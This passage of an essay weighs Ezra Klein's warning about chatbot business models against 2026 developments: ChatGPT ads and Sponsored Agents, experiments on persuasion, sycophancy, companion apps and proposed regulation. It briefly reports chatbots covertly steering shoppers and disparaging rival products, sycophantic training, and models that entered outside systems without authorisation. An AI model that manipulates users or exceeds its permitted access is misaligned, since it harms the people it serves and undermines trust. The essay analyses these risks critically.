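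Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that the test involved some US advertisers. Users can ask the agent about a product's specifications and uses, compare options and visit the company's website. OpenAI labels the conversation as advertising and says it keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

A Sponsored Agent that promotes its sponsor's products is using commercial persuasion, which changed far more choices in the e-book experiment than placement did. But Klein feared a chatbot that people trusted as their own while it secretly worked for someone else. Using a Sponsored Agent is closer to asking a shop assistant for help, because the user clicks an advertisement, sees a label and can go back to ChatGPT's ordinary answer. The agent also seems to lack the long acquaintance with the user that Klein found frightening, if OpenAI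 does withhold earlier conversations from it.

The comparison with a shop is imperfect because a sponsored chat inside ChatGPT looks much like the conversation that led to it, while a shop assistant doesn't look or sound like the adviser who sent the customer there. Claw Times worried that users could find it harder to tell the two chats apart. Agreeing to talk to a seller also doesn't protect people from everything the seller might do. Labels made little difference to the e-book shoppers, and an agent that helps someone compare products could play down the rivals, as the models in that study did. A great deal therefore depends on what businesses may instruct their agents to do.

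Choi reported that the same set of announcements included a new OpenAI feature that adjusts an advertisement's wording to the context of the conversation, without the user having to click. The text stays inside a labelled advertisement, so the answer remains independent, but a model would be tailoring a sales message to what a particular person has just said. This is closer to Klein's fear than a fixed advertisement is, though a line or two of copy gives a model much less room to persuade than a whole conversation does.

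### Whether payment has changed the answers

Klein's second prediction, that advertising would shape what chatbots say, has come true for Sponsored Agents, which exist to speak for advertisers. For ChatGPT's ordinary answers, the main evidence is OpenAI's own account and the browser analysis, and neither shows that a payment changed what ChatGPT wrote.

OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust, and in August that those measures remained strong. These results are weak evidence of whether ChatGPT's answers are biased. Most of the e-book shoppers did not notice when a chatbot was steering them, so people could go on trusting ChatGPT even if its answers favoured advertisers.

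A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times, before and after a company starts advertising, and count how often it recommends that company's products. A bias as large as the one in the e-book experiment would show up quickly. A bias of one or two percentage points would be much harder to detect, because OpenAI keeps changing its models for other reasons. Across a billion users, even a bias that small could be worth a lot of money.

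## Is the business model the right danger to watch, and what could be done?

Klein's column seems to have drawn few direct replies. The closest is probably Wiblin's objection that people who fear extinction already blame competition between companies. The most relevant arguments come from the 2026 dispute over ChatGPT's advertisements, though they were not replies to Klein.

### Whether users would leave a biased chatbot

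Altman thinks that users would stop a company from letting advertisers pay to influence its answers. In his post about Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, reproduced in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*, he wrote, "We are not stupid and we know our users would reject that." People use a chatbot for advice only if they believe the advice, and they can switch to a rival in a minute. A company that took money for recommendations could therefore lose more from departing users than it gained from advertisers. Perplexity's decision to stop selling ads is consistent with this view.

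However, users can only punish steering they notice, and fewer than one in four of the e-book shoppers noticed it without a warning. Users can also suspect the wrong company. Before OpenAI began its test, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* that speculation was rampant among users who believed they saw paid placements in ChatGPT's answers. If people suspect all chatbots, biased or not, a company gains little by being honest. Schneier thinks companies that rely on subscriptions will have to earn trust through commitments that outsiders can verify.

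Critics also point to Google, where the change was slow. Schneier notes that advertising typically brings in 80% to 90% of Google's revenue, and that paid placements in its results are now sometimes indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Most users stayed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights applies the writer Cory Doctorow's theory of "enshittification" to ChatGPT. In this theory, a platform first attracts users, then turns to business customers once it is large, and finally extracts money from its ordinary users. No single step is bad enough to make many people leave, and leaving gets harder over time. A chatbot that remembers someone's job, family and half-finished projects is harder to replace than a search engine.

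The comparison with Google is limited because a US court has ruled Google a monopolist, whereas ChatGPT has strong competitors, at least one of them without ads. Fear of losing users probably protects people from a sudden, crude sale of answers to advertisers, but it protects them much less if the change is gradual.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the company began testing ads in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In a New York Times essay, which The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* summarises, she wrote that the first ads would probably follow OpenAI's principles. She worried that later ones would not, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook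 as a precedent, saying it had promised strong data protection and then weakened it under pressure from advertising.

The record so far doesn't show whether Hitzig is right. OpenAI moved from fixed advertisements to Sponsored Agents in seven months, but this broke no promise because it had already described conversational ads in January. Google's decline took about two decades, so ten months of good behaviour by OpenAI would not show that she is wrong.

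### Whether free access justifies the ads

Altman also defends advertising on grounds of fairness, saying that OpenAI needs to bring AI "to billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions" (Fortune, 2026). Many people would accept ads if the alternative is no chatbot at all.

The economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* supports him up to a point. It describes a single company that sets the quality, price and amount of advertising for each of its plans, knowing that people differ in how much they value good answers. With subscriptions alone, the company offers nothing useful to those who value the service least, even if they would pay a little, because a decent cheap plan would tempt its best customers to switch down. Formally, it serves a person only if this quantity, the "virtual value", is positive:

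θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

Here θ is how much the person values quality, F(θ) is the share of people who value it no more than that, and f(θ) measures how many people are clustered around that value. If people's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expression becomes 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below one half. The bottom half of the population would therefore get nothing, though advertising can make some of them worth serving.

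But in the model, plans with some ads become worse than they would be under pure subscription. This gives premium customers a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. In some settings, a moderate cap on advertising is better for consumers as a whole than either a ban or no limit. These results are theoretical and apply to a monopolist. The model also assumes that people know how much the ads spoil the service when they choose a plan, so it leaves out the case Klein feared most, in which they don't know.

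Hitzig does not think advertising is wrong in itself and accepts that somebody has to pay for expensive models. But according to Gizmodo, she wrote that people had confided in ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God, partly because they thought they were talking to something with "no ulterior agenda". She argued that advertising built on this archive could manipulate people in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

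Her point about consent is a good one. Someone who described a failing marriage to ChatGPT in 2024 could not have taken advertisers into account. The prediction about manipulation is less certain, since there is little evidence of slow, unseen influence, and users can turn personalisation off. Even so, although Altman's argument justifies showing ads to people who can't pay, it does little to justify choosing those ads from their old conversations. Free access does not depend on those conversations, since an ad for grocery delivery under a recipe can be chosen using only the question the user has just asked.

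Hitzig suggested other ways to pay for access or protect users. Business customers could subsidise everyone else, independent bodies could have real power over how companies use data, or users could hold their data in cooperatives on a Swiss model. OpenAI already does something like the first. Since advertising is still a small part of its income, subscriptions, business sales and investors' money probably fund most free use.

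### Advertising or attachment

Replika, which Klein named when he described chatbots that manipulate people, is a subscription app. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) describes a married man who had spent $10,000 in-app on a virtual girlfriend by the time his wife found out. The company made its money from the man's attachment and didn't need advertisers to pay for the conversations.

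Chatbots can also flatter users without advertising. Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* that the major models are still far more sycophantic than people are, because developers choose to train models that please users. According to The Decoder's summary, when the ads had only just arrived, Hitzig accused OpenAI of having made ChatGPT more flattering despite internal warnings.

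Different revenue models reward different behaviour. A company that sells in-app purchases earns more when users want more from the companion, and one that sells advertising gains from every extra visit. With a flat subscription, each extra message adds to the company's computing bill, so its ideal customer pays every month but rarely uses the companion, as with a gym membership. Even then, the company wants people to dread cancelling, and getting them attached to the companion is a good way to achieve that.

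Much of what Klein feared therefore comes from optimising for engagement, and a ban on advertising would not end it. But advertising adds a conflict of interest that flattery does not create. A company that sells companionship has to keep its customers pleased, even if the result is bad for them, whereas a company that sells persuasion to advertisers can profit by talking a user into a flight at twice the price, and the user may never find out.

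One product can also combine the two. Figueroa, a legal scholar at Durham University, worries about promotions inside companion chats, including chats that users already pay for. He concedes that the economic damage from any one promotion is likely to look trivial, but thinks that promotions at scale would corrupt the conversation. This is close to Klein's picture of a chatbot that befriends a person and then uses what it has learned. So Klein was right to say "business model", which also covers subscriptions and purchases, but he probably focused too much on advertising.

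### Whether loss of control is the greater danger

People who fear losing control of AI would object to Klein's priorities because they think misaligned systems, which pursue goals nobody intended, are the greater threat. A person can return a bad purchase, and a country can outlaw deceptive ads, but humanity might not get a second chance after losing control of a system more capable than itself.

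In the 80,000 Hours interview, Klein said that the most plausible harms were the least spectacular, and that larger harms required more speculation about how AI would develop. That was a fair description in 2023. But in 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems. These intrusions were far from catastrophic, but they did happen, whereas nobody has shown that a payment changed one of ChatGPT's ordinary answers. Loss of control therefore no longer looks more distant than commercial persuasion.

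There is still an argument for Klein's ranking. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, argues that AI could gradually corrode liberal democracy without any malfunction or malicious user, by amplifying trends such as the concentration of capital. Other things being equal, a danger that needs fewer conditions is more likely. But the ranking also depends on severity. Someone who thinks that loss of control could kill everyone will put it first even at a low probability, and experiments on shoppers should not change that person's mind.

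Klein's better answer is that competition increases both dangers. He imagined a court case that reveals internal OpenAI emails, in which staff say that a model isn't ready and is still easy to trick, but the leadership insists on beating Google to market. A company in such a hurry could release a chatbot that manipulates its users or one that the company cannot control. His example of the trading fund is about loss of control, and the business model provides the motive.

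I think this is true as far as it goes, but it doesn't go all the way.

Competition explains why a company might release a dangerous system early, but not why the system is dangerous. A public laboratory with no rivals could still build an AI with the wrong goals, because researchers have no reliable way to check a model's goals. A commenter on the essay by Schneier and Sanders made a related objection, that freely available models let anyone hack cheaply, so the capability is the problem no matter who owns it.

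The ranking of dangers matters most where the remedies conflict. Schneier and Sanders dismiss pauses in AI research and government screening of the strongest models because, they argue, these measures ignore the social problems behind the technology. Someone who fears losing control of AI would want those measures.

### Removing the need for advertisers

Klein admitted in the interview that he had no plausible policy ready, but he sketched several ideas. One was public money for AI that works on problems without an obvious business model, such as those in science and medicine. This would address the first step of his argument, that companies must look for revenue because chatbots are costly.

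Schneier and Sanders offer a working example in Apertus, a model built by Swiss public institutions. The institutions trained it on data licensed for use with AI, using existing public computers and hydropower. Its developers have no advertisers to please. But others can still sell ads, so Apertus protects only the people who use it. A government could also be tempted to use a public chatbot for its own persuasion, a risk that fits Klein's worry about states.

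A ban on advertising would attack the next step directly, and the Youth AI Privacy Act, a US Senate bill, would ban it for minors. When the bill was introduced, Sen. Edward Markey's office said it would also forbid features that encourage minors to spend more time with a chatbot, such as push alerts, and would let chatbots personalise replies to minors only with recently collected data. The bill therefore treats advertising and engagement as separate problems, which seems right. The Senate Commerce Committee passed it unanimously on 5 August, according to Markey's office (2026). The privacy group EPIC noted in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) that the committee had weakened some provisions and removed individuals' right to sue.

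### Making manipulation expensive

Klein's other proposals would leave companies free to sell ads but make it costly to change people's behaviour by harmful means. He wanted the companies that build the underlying models to bear more legal liability. He compared the models to a microwave oven. The manufacturer is not to blame if someone uses the oven as a club, but it is to blame if the oven explodes when a four-year-old pounds on the buttons. By the same standard, a developer would be liable for harms it could reasonably have predicted and tested for.

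Liability works best when the harm is large and the victim knows about it. It is better suited to a model that helps somebody attack a power grid than to one that sells a million people a slightly worse book, because few of the buyers would notice and none would have lost enough to hire a lawyer.

Klein also wanted release standards. He thought "You need to achieve X before you can release a product" was a more winnable political position than a call to slow down. But he doubted that auditors understood the models well enough, and worried that a weak audit would only make a product look safe. Those doubts apply less to commercial persuasion than to hidden goals, because an auditor can ask a chatbot the same shopping question with and without a sponsor and compare the answers.

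Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers adults and applies however a company makes its money. A chatbot that pushed a desperate person into a ruinous loan might cause enough harm to fall under the ban, but one that disparaged rival e-books almost certainly would not.

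### Telling users who paid

Disclosure rules aim at the last of Klein's fears, that chatbots will influence people without their noticing. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced such a bill on 25 August 2026, according to his office's announcement, *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose Paid Content* (2026). Unlike Markey's bill, it is not limited to minors.

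The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) covers paid mentions, rankings and omissions, even in general advice where the user never asked about a product. It also covers answers that rely on a system prompt or training data that a third party has supplied or funded under a commercial arrangement. Users could ask whether payment had influenced any response in the conversation, and companies could not instruct a chatbot to deny it. People injured by a violation could claim their actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. This would partly solve the problem of harms too small to sue over.

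The bill has two weaknesses. First, it would require companies to identify the relationship, for instance as a paid promotion, but not to explain how the chatbot will try to persuade. Labels of that sort barely helped the e-book shoppers, whereas a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions halved its influence on political views. Second, the bill applies only when a company has a deal with a third party, so a company that trained its model on its own engagement figures would have nothing to disclose.

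### Limiting attachment and personal data

Klein thought chatbots were suited to manipulation because they seem human and learn about the user. China has gone furthest in regulating such manipulation. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* provides a translation. Providers may not make users emotionally dependent or emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They must show a reminder to anyone who has used the service for two hours without a break, must let users leave promptly, and may not offer minors virtual partners.

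These rules would apply to the virtual girlfriend whether her maker earned money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases. But they cover only services with continuous emotional interaction, and exclude customer service, question-answering and work assistants that lack it. They would not cover a chatbot that recommends a sponsored flight in a businesslike tone. Figueroa's proposal would partly fill that gap by prohibiting undisclosed promotion in companion chats and keeping commercial conversations clearly separate. OpenAI's labelled Sponsored Agents seem to meet that standard on paper.

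Other proposals would restrict how companies use chat data. EPIC (2026) has drafted a model bill that protects adults as well as children and limits the use of chat logs for targeted advertising, which EPIC says Meta has already begun. This would address Hitzig's complaint about the archive, but companies could still match an ad to the current question. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), some state bills go further and would ban the use of any user input for advertising. A few would also make companies liable for certain harms to minors, without letting them disclaim that liability, which is close to what Klein had in mind.

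The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 bills on chatbots across 37 states. Many of the protections concern children, and adults who ask a chatbot what to buy have received less attention. MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reported that in September California enacted limits on teenagers' interactions with chatbots. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of one bill, SB 1119, describes a ban on using children's data to target advertising at them, including through product placement.

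The companies are also helping to write the rules. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to word state safety laws to exempt some of their key products. A law that covered companion apps but not general-purpose assistants would miss the chatbots that most people ask for advice.
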